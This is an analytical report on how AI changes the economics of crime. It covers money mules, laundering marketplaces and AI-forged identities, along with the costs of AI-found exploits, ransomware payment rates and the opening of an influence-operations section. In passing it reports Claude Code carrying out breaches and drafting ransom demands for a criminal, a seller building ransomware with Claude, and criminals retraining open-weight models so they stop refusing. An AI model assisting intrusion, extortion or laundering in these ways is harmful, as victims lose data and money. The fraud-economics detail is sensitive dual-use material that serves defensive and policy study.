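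| | Before the bank finds out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief's gain equals the mule's loss, so Florêncio and Herley describe the mule as the real victim. In their account, the stolen password mainly makes the job look genuine. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

Banks reverse many such transfers. Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs's reports of five thefts from American organisations, which Regulation E doesn't protect. The thieves took about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or recovered $4 million of it. Stealing small sums and hoping nobody notices doesn't work well either. To have an even chance of extracting $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10, a thief would need a detection risk below 0.07% on each one.

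Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than money mules. Researchers watching a single botnet, Torpig, saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled one transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. Emptying all of Torpig's accounts would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, estimated that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. *Phishing and Money Mules*, a 2010 paper by Florêncio and Herley, identified recruiting mules as the bottleneck.

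Password prices are a partial test of this idea. If emptying accounts were easy, criminals would bid the price of a password up to nearly the amount they could steal with it. But in 2007 the security company Symantec found accounts it valued at $5.3 billion on sale for $163 million, about 3% of that. Other sellers wanted $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million. Sellers who accept such prices leave nearly all the value to whoever can get the money out.

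But those were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published observation of a completed sale. A login might be cheap because it no longer works or the seller made it up. The same doubt applies to the more recent median price of $5 that Nurmi and colleagues found for access to an infected computer. Low prices show that a typical advertised login is worth little, but they can't show that a shortage of mules is the reason. The counts of passwords and mules are better evidence for that.

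### Twice as many logins, the same number of mules

Let L be the number of stolen logins, u the share that lead to an account worth emptying, M the number of mules, and c the number of transfers each mule can take before the bank freezes the account. The number of transfers a thief can attempt is the smaller of two quantities:

transfers = min(u × L, c × M)

Suppose a thief gets 1,000 logins a month at $5 each, and 2% of them give access to accounts with at least $9,000. The thief also recruits ten mules at $500 each, and every mule can take one transfer. Banks stop half the transfers, and the thief keeps $8,100 from each of the others.

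| | Transfers attempted | Money kept | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logins, 10 mules | 10 | $40,500 | $10,000 | $30,500 |
| 2,000 logins, 10 mules | 10 | $40,500 | $15,000 | $25,500 |
| 1,000 logins, 20 mules | 20 | $81,000 | $15,000 | $66,000 |

Doubling the logins costs this thief $5,000 and brings in no extra money. An AI phishing tool that supplied all the logins for free would save the thief $5,000 but wouldn't increase the amount stolen. Ten more mules would more than double the profit. With 30 mules, the thief would run out of accounts worth emptying, and more logins would become valuable again.

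Extra logins could also help by letting the thief choose richer accounts. That benefit is small where each mule can only take just under $10,000, the level at which American banks have to report cash transactions. Business accounts can hold much more, but the thief would still need more than 50 mules to move $500,000 in sums that size.

### When victims send the money themselves

Florêncio and Herley wrote only about passwords stolen from American consumers. In romance-baiting and many other scams, the account owner makes the payment, and Regulation E generally doesn't cover transfers the customer has authorised. The bank also has less reason to be suspicious, since the owner is logging in from their usual device.

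*The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes two ways that victims of investment scams pay. Some send money directly to the accounts of mules or shell companies, believing that they are investing. Others buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate exchange and connect their digital wallet to a fake investment platform, which empties it. In the second case, the victim does the mule's job by converting the money into a form that the bank can't recall. An AI that persuades people to do this helps with cash-out as well as deception, whereas a thief who uses AI to steal passwords still has to find mules.

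A US court case shows how much scammers have increased their capacity to launder money. Daren Li, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering, ran a syndicate that registered 74 shell companies in the United States to launder nearly $80 million from victims, or more than $1 million per company. Moving the same amount would have taken at least 8,000 of the mules Krebs described.

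Instant payments help thieves because a mule can pass the money on before the victim notices. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to let customers send transfers that arrive within ten seconds. They must also check that the recipient's name matches the account, but this does little against mules, since a scammer can give the victim the mule's real name.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the bill, so the receiving bank now loses money when it fails to spot a mule account. Banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which restores some of the time they lost when payments became instant.

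### Laundering with a deposit

Scammers who lack mules can hire them. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025, used internal documents and interviews to describe how this worked at Huione, a Cambodian financial group. One of its affiliates, Huione Guarantee, ran thousands of chat groups on the messaging app Telegram, where scammers could find a "matchmaker" with a network of mules. The matchmaker and mules paid a deposit, which Huione Guarantee held and could use to compensate a scammer if someone ran off with the money. Florêncio and Herley had thought criminal markets would stay small because criminals can't enforce contracts, and the deposits addressed that problem.

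For a scam in the United States, the matchmaker typically took 15% for himself and his mules, so if a victim sent $40,000, the scammer received $34,000. Laundering money inside China cost up to 60% after a crackdown in which the authorities arrested thousands of people and froze large sums. At that rate, the scammer would keep only $16,000 of the $40,000.

Launderers' 15% fee suggests that they aren't the scarce input in American scams, since scarce launderers could demand most of the proceeds. Even free laundering would raise the scammer's income by only 18%, while in China it could raise income two and a half times. The fee isn't the full cost, because a scammer may also lose money that a bank freezes when nobody is at fault.

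The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, found that criminal groups prefer Chinese launderers partly for their lower fees (Washington Times, 2025). The fees may be low partly because these launderers have other customers. Wealthy people who want to move more money out of China than the government allows need money abroad, which criminals have. A launderer who serves both groups can afford to charge the criminals less.

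The size of the trade is uncertain. Chainalysis's estimate for Chinese-language networks in 2025 is $16.1 billion, while the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* cites a figure of more than $100 billion from a rival company, TRM Labs.

Parts of the laundering process are still limited by the need for human labor. A January 2026 Chainalysis analysis, carried by Asia Times, divides these laundering networks into six kinds of service. One kind sells tainted cryptocurrency at a discount, sometimes of 10% to 20%, and has automated much of the work. By the end of 2025, it was clearing its largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes, and it had taken 236 days to handle its first $1 billion. Money mule services took 1,277 days to reach that total. They remain mostly manual because recruits have to move the money through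 their own accounts. One vendor warned that same-day requests depended on whether mules were available, and charged about $4,200 extra for long trips.

### What closing the markets achieved

In May 2025, FinCEN moved to cut Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione's market, Huione Guarantee. The market had handled at least $31 billion by then, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Its merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, which Huione partly owned. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that within about six weeks, Tudou was taking in as much as Huione had before the ban.

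Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, after handling another $14.6 billion. China secured the extradition of Huione's chairman in April, and the US Department of Justice seized an account behind Huione Guarantee in June. By then, much of the business had moved to a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, which was handling $35 million a day. Telegram had banned Xinbi in 2025 too, but let it return, arguing that such markets gave Chinese users a way around capital controls.

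The United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi in September 2026, obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels and seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that more than 4,600 vendors had been selling there. The seizure equaled only about a day and a half of the market's business, so losing the channels and the ability to hold money safely may hurt Xinbi more. Payments on all three markets were in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The company that issues Tether can freeze it, so not every cryptocurrency payment is final. Xinbi's administrators told users that they would switch to another currency, which is harder to seize.

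Telegram channels are easier to replace than the pharmacy spammers' banks were, and the mules and matchmakers can keep working while they look for a new place to advertise. Closing a market probably makes launderers harder to find for a while, but it doesn't remove many of them.

### Talk about AI on a fraud forum

If AI were making cash-out much easier, fraudsters might be discussing it. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for such discussion on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, which people can reach only with anonymising software. The study covers nine communities from February 2018 to January 2026, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 50,761 accounts. The researchers started with the forum's main fraud community, followed its references to others, and sorted the nine into six stages of a fraud, from gaining technical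 skills to extracting the money.

They then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of chatbots sold to criminals.

| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
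| Identity | Fake IDs, forgeries | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. About 97% of them are in the first three stages, where people mostly share knowledge. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on the operational stages.

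The table supports a narrower conclusion. The hacking community stands out for how often it mentions AI, but relative to their size, the identity communities mention it as often as the communities that discuss fraud methods. The laundering community mentioned AI only five times, though at the fraud-method communities' rate it would still have had only about 19 mentions. Its first mention came 27 months after ChatGPT's release, which isn't surprising given how few there were in total.

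Forum discussion of AI is also a poor measure of how much criminals use it. Someone who asks about ChatGPT may never use it in a fraud, and a launderer with a method that works has good reason to keep quiet about it. Others may buy a service that relies on AI without knowing or caring that it does. And the Chinese-language networks that launder so much scam money advertise on Telegram, so an English-language forum would reveal little about them.

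The study is more informative about which users write the most. The 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages wrote 48.4% of the content, while 71.6% of users were active in only one stage. Only 89 users were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier stage, and they wrote 6.8% of the content.

Sundriyal and colleagues also argue that each of the later stages has its own specialists, because fewer people than expected are active in more than one of them. But their method seems to ignore the size of each community. It predicts about as many shared users between banks and laundering (892) as between hacking and laundering (895), although the hacking community has seven times as many users as the banks community. A simpler comparison suggests that banks and laundering share more users than expected, since 12.5% of the 2,065 people who wrote in the banks community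 also wrote about laundering, compared with 6.9% of all users.

Posts about laundering drew a median of four comments, more than posts about any other stage. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each case needs its own advice, or that mistakes are serious enough for people to ask others to check their plans. If so, a chatbot that answers detailed questions may be most useful for laundering, and the researchers expect any substantial operational use of AI to appear there first.

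### Recruiting mules and inventing them

In Florêncio and Herley's account, recruiting a mule is itself a scam. The thief advertises a job, answers the applicants and persuades a few of them to do something that will probably ruin them. AI can reduce the cost of this work, as it can for advance-fee letters. It could write convincing advertisements in any language, answer every applicant and coach recruits through the transfer. This could ease the shortage of mules that limits how much stolen money thieves can get out. AI helps less with recruiting people who knowingly rent out their accounts, since money matters more to them than persuasion. The advertisements in Chainalysis's sample openly warn them that they will bear the legal consequences.

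A thief could also avoid recruitment by opening accounts in the names of people who don't exist. Florêncio and Herley thought this would be hard in large numbers because American banks required applicants to bring a government document to a branch, usually in view of a camera. Many banks now open accounts online using a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face, both of which AI can help forge.

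Hong Kong police said criminals used eight stolen identity cards to register 54 bank accounts and apply for 90 loans in the summer of 2023, and fooled facial recognition with deepfakes at least 20 times. In early 2024, the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange with a fake image of a British passport from OnlyFake, a website that claimed to use AI and charged $15 per document. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made by AI and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds.

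It is much less clear how common this has become. Elad Fouks, who monitors fraud for Chainalysis, told the New York Times in 2025 that AI had made it easier for mules to create the fake identities some of them use. The US Treasury's March 2026 money laundering assessment includes AI among the tools criminals use to move money, according to Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026). A summary by the software company DataWalk, *The 2026 US Treasury Risk Assessments*, adds that criminals use AI to create identities "at scale". Neither source gives a number. Entrust, which sells identity checks, reported that digital forgeries of documents rose 244% in 2024, but that figure counts the forgeries it caught, not the accounts criminals managed to open.

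Even a low success rate could be worth a lot to the thief in the earlier example. Suppose each application with a forged document costs $20 and one in ten succeeds. A hundred applications would cost $2,000 and produce ten accounts, as many as the thief has mules, with no commission to pay. If banks still stop half the transfers, the new accounts would bring in $45,000 and raise monthly profit from $30,500 to $73,500. This $43,000 increase is far more than the $5,000 the thief could save by getting passwords for free.

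Banks can respond by asking for a live video call, checking whether one device has made many applications, or reading the chip in a passport, which a forged photograph can't imitate. But each account in this example is worth $4,500 on average, so the thief makes money even if the bank catches most forgeries, as long as more than one application in 225 succeeds. Limiting what new accounts can do makes a larger difference. If they could receive no more than $500, each would be worth $250 to the thief, who would then need about one application in 12 to succeed.

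## Software exploits and extortion: when scarce skill gets a price

Phishing and scams need a person who clicks, replies or pays. An intruder can instead use an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in software, to break in and then hold an organisation's files to ransom. These attacks were skill-bound, because few people have been able to write a new exploit for well-defended software. They had to learn in detail how a large program works, find an error its developers had missed, and use it to take control of the machine despite protections built to prevent that. The work could take an expert weeks, and a criminal without the expertise couldn't make up for the lack by working longer.

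A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has announced and fixed, but that remains on machines where the fix hasn't been installed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes N-days as more dangerous in some ways, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Even so, it cites an analysis of 25 N-days from 2020 in which 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

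### What criminals could already buy

Most criminals never had to write an exploit. Nurmi and colleagues report that in 2022 a criminal could rent RedLine, a program that steals saved passwords, for $125 to $200 a month, or buy it for $1,000. Brokers sold access to company networks, usually for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market for attack tools, including exploits, to find out what leads criminals to adopt new attacks. Related research by Allodi found that exploits there cost at least as much as software companies paid people who reported flaws, and that sellers replaced old exploits more slowly than many people assumed.

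An unskilled criminal with $1,000 could already attack machines whose owners were slow to install fixes, but couldn't buy a reliable zero-day for an up-to-date phone. A broker that supplied governments was offering up to $2.5 million for the best phone zero-days.

### Why most weaknesses go unused

Cheap tools did less harm than one might expect. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), start from a survey in which 20% of people said they had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Nothing like 20% of people lose money to hackers each year. Florêncio and Herley explain the gap by pointing out that a mass attack has to pay on average, across everyone the criminal attacks, including all the people it fails on. In simplified form, the attack is profitable only if

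(1 − b) × N × A > C

where N is the number of people attacked, A is the average of each person's chance of falling for it multiplied by what the criminal would gain, b is the chance that a bank or other company stops the theft, and C is the cost of attacking all N people.

They give the example of someone who uses their dog's name as the password to a bank account holding $100. Suppose 1% of people do this, and software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then succeeds on one person in a million. Attacking a million people therefore yields $100, and if 100 criminals have the same idea, each can expect to make $1.

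AI doesn't make this attack profitable. In the spear phishing trials, researching one person and writing them an email cost about three cents, or $30,000 for a million people. Even if every account held $10,000 and there were no rivals, the criminal would lose $20,000. People with bad passwords are safe from this attack because too few others make the same mistake, and a criminal can't find them without paying to check everyone.

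Cheaper searching does help attackers when a larger share of targets are weak or each target is worth more. Florêncio and Herley also restrict their model to mass attacks on consumers. A company with millions of dollars at stake is worth studying individually for an attacker, so it can't rely on other companies' good habits to protect it.

### Obscure software and private secrets

In the spring of 2025, Carlini and colleagues looked for weak targets by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. They wrote to the developers, and only one replied and fixed the problem.

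The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per serious flaw. The researchers thought this was too expensive for criminals, since companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws. The true cost was higher, because somebody had to check the 54 reports. At half an hour each and the American wage of $34.55 an hour from the phishing studies, checking would add about $930, for a total of about $1,200, or $400 per serious flaw.

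A bounty is a poor measure of what a criminal could earn, though. The three extensions had up to 3,000 users between them. If a criminal could use the flaws to infect a tenth of those users' computers and sell access at $5 each, the median price that Nurmi and colleagues found, the income would be $1,500, slightly more than the cost. This estimate is generous, because a flaw in an extension usually gives an attacker much less than control of the computer. But the attack was already close enough to breaking even that a fall in its cost could make it profitable.

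Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could find the private information needed to tailor an extortion demand to each victim. Their stand-in for stolen files was half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

A conventional scanning tool found about 300 apparent passwords for $1.50, and nearly a third of them were wrong. Language models found more than 600, over 95% of them correct, for $60 to $100. The difference was greater in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. In a sample of the documents translated into those languages, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each, while the model did almost as well as in English.

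Finding a secret that nobody had written down in one place took a better model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each person's emails and inferred that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Reading everyone's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. Searching a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, turned up 12 with genuinely sensitive financial information, or more than $800 for each one.

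These prices are out of date. By late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was charging $0.28 per million tokens read, less than a tenth of the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a model that scored higher on common coding tests. The table lists the same work at an assumed tenth of its original cost, which is probably cautious for late 2026, including $3,000 for the Enron search.

| Task | Cost in the experiments | At a tenth of the price | Cost per result at the lower price |
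|---|---|---|---|
| Search 200 browser extensions | $270 | $27 | $9 per serious flaw |
| Look for secrets in 150 people's email | $3,000 | $300 | $2 per person |
| Search a million images | $10,000 | $1,000 | $83 per useful image |
| Operate a bank's website to make a transfer | $3 | $0.30 | $0.30 per attempt |

The last of these worked only in a simulation, since the real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying someone new.

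Even at $2 per person searched, blackmailing ordinary people may not be profitable. The Enron search found one affair among 150 employees. If everyone with such a secret paid $577, the average payment in the sextortion study, the criminal would make $3.85 per person searched. That is less than the combined cost of the $2 search and the $5 to buy access to the computer. It would be profitable for someone who already controlled the computers for another purpose, if more than half of the people with secrets paid. Finding other kinds of secret would increase the income. A company's files are a better target because the company can afford to pay thousands of times more.

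### What a new exploit costs

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that models weren't good at finding new flaws in popular software. Within a year that was no longer true, and researchers had begun to publish what each result cost.

The clearest prices come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Someone who finds a flaw in one can often take the money directly, with no victim to persuade and no bank to reverse the transfer, though they still have to launder the money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 on a simulated copy of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the model found two flaws worth a total of $3,694.

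The search made a profit of $109 per flaw, but it would have lost nearly $1,000 without the smaller of the two finds. Four days after the model found that smaller flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000, so there was already competition for even small sums. The larger flaw would have been worth almost $19,000 at the contract's peak a few months earlier. Across the researchers' wider set of contracts, income from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complicated the attack was.

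By May 2026 the models were much better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, on 12 contracts that attackers had robbed since January. In simulation, it exploited all 12 and took $35 million. But the researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure leaves out what a thief would spend searching contracts that have no flaw.

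Mythos also found flaws in ordinary software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The most serious had been there for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the more realistic price. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

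In their study of N-days, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Mythos the fixes for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced none.

| Result | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New flaw in a smart contract, with exploit | October 2025 | $1,738 |
| Linux exploit, starting from a known flaw | April 2026 | under $1,000 |
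| Search of OpenBSD, several dozen flaws | April 2026 | under $20,000 |
| Windows exploit, starting from a fix | June 2026 | about $2,000 |
| Improved attack on the HAWK signature scheme | July 2026 | about $100,000 |

If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes two to four weeks to write a Windows exploit, the labor costs $8,000 to $16,000. By that guess, Mythos is four to eight times cheaper. The saving probably matters less than the wider access. A criminal who couldn't find such an expert at any price can now buy the exploit, so the attack is limited by cost rather than skill.

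These exploits are only part of an attack. The Windows ones work only for someone who is already running programs on the machine, and the researchers' Firefox exploits ran against one browser component in isolation. An attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, which the tests didn't cover.

HAWK, the last entry in the table, was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field, took about 60 hours to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the work needed to break it from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

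A ransomware gang could afford $100,000, but it would have gained nothing from this result because nobody was using HAWK. Cryptographic attacks are also harder to check than most exploits. Mythos also took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Running an exploit usually shows whether it works, so a criminal needs much less expertise to judge whether the model has succeeded.

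### When more criminals will have such models

Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that defenders could use it first. How long that helps depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so a criminal can run one privately and train it not to refuse. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models in general ability.

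The gap may have been even shorter for finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, that some open-source models were finding flaws at a similar level. Writing exploits is harder. In the Windows tests, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the 21 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos, but couldn't use any of them to gain full control. An open-weight model that matches Mythos at finding flaws could therefore still be well behind at exploiting them.

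In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to become widely available in six to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Even if criminals get them by then, a large crime wave would follow only if a lack of exploits had been the main thing holding criminals back.

### Ransomware: who breaks in and who pays

Ransomware is a good test of this, because the gangs have divided up the skilled work. A developer writes the ransomware and rents it to affiliates, who break into companies and usually keep about 80% of each ransom. An affiliate who can't break in can buy access from a broker. The victim pays in cryptocurrency, and a launderer converts it into spendable money. So a shortage of people who can write exploits limits only part of the business.

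Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, publishes figures every quarter. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, a record low. The average payment was $376,941 and the median was $140,000. When the gang had stolen data without locking any files, 19% paid.

On those figures, 100 victims bring in about $8.7 million. The table shows how much various improvements would be worth to the gangs.

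| Change | Gain per 100 victims |
|---|---|
| A free exploit for each victim, instead of one costing $2,000 | $0.2 million |
| Four more victims pay | $1.5 million |
| Twice as many victims, with the same share paying | $8.7 million |

The first row overstates AI's value, since gangs can use one exploit against many victims. They would gain far more from persuading a few more companies to pay than from saving money on exploits. AI could still be worth a lot to them if it let them break into twice as many companies that were equally likely to pay.

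Recent experience suggests that this last condition is hard to meet. According to Chainalysis, ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to roughly $820 million in 2025. Gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but their total income fell slightly. Some of those claims are surely false, and Chainalysis can't see every payment. Still, if a shortage of break-ins had been the main limit on income, income should have risen with the number of victims.

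Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports an average payment of $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026, almost three times the previous quarter's. The median was $150,000, close to its level in late 2025. The gap suggests that a few victims paid very large sums while the typical payment hardly changed.

A larger survey found a payment rate close to Coveware's 23%. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 48% of those victims paid the ransom, which is about 27% of all victims surveyed. The remaining difference could easily arise because organisations that answer a survey differ from those that hire a negotiator.

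Victims have good reasons not to pay. A company with backups doesn't need a key to unlock its files, and one that pays to keep stolen data secret can't be sure the gang will delete it. Better exploits don't change either reason, but the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues describe might, because a gang could use it to find the few files a company most fears losing control of and set a price the company can afford. If AI raised the payment rate for stolen data from 19% to 25%, income from those attacks would rise by almost a third.

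### What AI has done in real intrusions

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The model helped to break in, chose which data to take, analysed victims' finances to set ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote the notes. The criminal still directed the campaign and gave the model its standing instructions.

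Attacking 17 organisations in a short time would normally take a team, so AI probably replaced several people. Anthropic didn't report how many victims paid, so the case is good evidence that AI lowers the cost of extortion but no evidence that it raises the payment rate.

The same threat report describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't have written the important parts without help. For that person the uplift was large, whereas the customers could already rent malware from somebody else at similar prices. (Evidence from criminal forums suggests that most beginners get less out of AI than this seller did.)

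A case from early 2026 better illustrates what stops an unskilled attacker. Amazon's security staff found that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged the attackers' own skills to be limited. They used no new exploits and broke into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. They mostly failed at anything more difficult, and when they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

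In this case, AI let people with little skill attack on a scale that once required a larger or more expert team. But the attacks succeeded only because hundreds of organisations had skipped basic precautions. Amazon thought the intruders were preparing to deploy ransomware, and it's unclear whether they earned anything.

### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Organisations take time to install fixes, so a faster attacker finds more machines still vulnerable. In laboratory tests, Mythos wrote its first Firefox exploit less than an hour after the researchers gave it the fix, and eight within about 12 hours. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues compare its Windows results with a Microsoft service that takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines and forces them to restart only on day 11.

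Criminals had become much faster at exploiting software flaws before they had help from AI models. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, another security company, reported in January 2026 that about 29% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public. A model that reads fixes quickly doesn't help attackers in those cases, because they didn't wait for the fix.

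A rough calculation gives the uplift in the other cases. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found in 2025 that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet. An attacker who needs five days therefore has 27 days to strike, while one who needs an hour has 32, or 19% more. The same speed-up would have made a far larger difference when attackers needed 63 days.

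AI could do more damage by increasing the number of flaws that attackers find worth exploiting. Attackers use only a small percentage of the flaws that companies announce each year. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws in the Windows tests as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos triggered 13 of those. If attackers can cheaply try every flaw, organisations can't safely postpone the fixes they used to consider low priority.

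Software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, more than any other method and up from 20% the year before (cited in Hive Security, 2026). Verizon's data normally end in the previous October, before Mythos existed, so better exploit-writing models can't explain much of this rise.

Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang used a single flaw to attack a record number of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025. Akira demanded less than gangs that pursue large companies, but an above-average share of its victims paid. This is the best evidence here that more exploits could bring in more money, at least for a gang that uses them early.

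The gains don't last, though. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes a security expert who has watched ransomware gangs rush to use the same cheap exploit, run out of vulnerable organisations within a couple of weeks, and go quiet until the next exploit appears. If AI supplies exploits faster, these quiet periods will be shorter. But the gangs will be competing for the same slow-to-patch companies each time, and companies tend to improve their defences after an attack.

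### Does skill still limit the criminal?

Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, argues that computers have separated skill from ability. In 1998, seven hackers told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and to the extent that was true, it was because they had spent years learning. Later, people with almost no knowledge could do damage using tools that others had written. Schneier thinks AI is quickly widening this gap between skill and ability, and that safeguards at the big AI companies will delay this by a few months at best, because small open models are just as good and will spread without safeguards.

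He's mostly right about ability. The Amazon case and the engineers' overnight exploits fit his description well. But he understates how much the choice of model matters, since in June 2026 even Anthropic's best public model couldn't do what Mythos did with Windows. That difference is one of timing, though, and it will probably shrink.

Golden Gate Institute accepts that AI will make particular tasks easier, but argues that the difficulty then moves to other steps. More attacks give defenders more chances to notice and block a technique. They may also attract the police, and gangs fear this enough that one apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. On this view, AI has large effects only if it eases the constraint that actually holds attackers back or makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

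The two arguments are partly about different things. Schneier is concerned with how many people could do damage, and worries about those who never absorbed the ethics that come with professional training. Someone who just wants to wreck a hospital's computers doesn't care whether the attack makes money. For criminals who do want money, the ransomware figures support Golden Gate's side. They have hit more victims without earning more, so for now they are short of victims who will pay.

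That could change if gangs turn to smaller victims. Suppose a break-in takes a week of a skilled affiliate's time, worth $4,000, and 23% of victims pay. If the affiliate keeps 80% of each ransom, the average ransom must be about $22,000 to break even, which rules out many small businesses. If AI does the same work for $200, an average of about $1,100 is enough. Chatbots could also handle the negotiations, which would otherwise cost too much for such small ransoms.

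Small companies are poorly prepared for this. In the Sophos survey, only 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals could encrypt data or demand money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Businesses with ten employees, which the survey didn't include, rarely have anyone whose job is to install fixes. These businesses have been relatively safe from skilled intruders partly because they weren't worth a week of an expert's time.

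## Political influence operations: cheap content, scarce audiences

In a covert influence operation, people try to sway political opinion while hiding who they are or whom they work for. Governments are behind many of these operations, often through contractors. The usual tools are fake social media accounts, invented news outlets and articles under false names. The audience doesn't pay anything, so the operator needs no money mules or launderers and can ignore most of the profit equation. The operator's main concern is the cost of changing one person's mind.

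The operator of a political influence campaign has to write the material, obtain accounts to post it from, replace the accounts that platforms remove, and get real people's attention. AI has made the writing almost free, but that will make campaigns larger only if writing was what limited them.

### The cost of a post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated what propagandists pay for short social media posts. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll factories" from 2014 to 2022 suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The cost of a handwritten post is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour, which averages 44 cents across those ranges.

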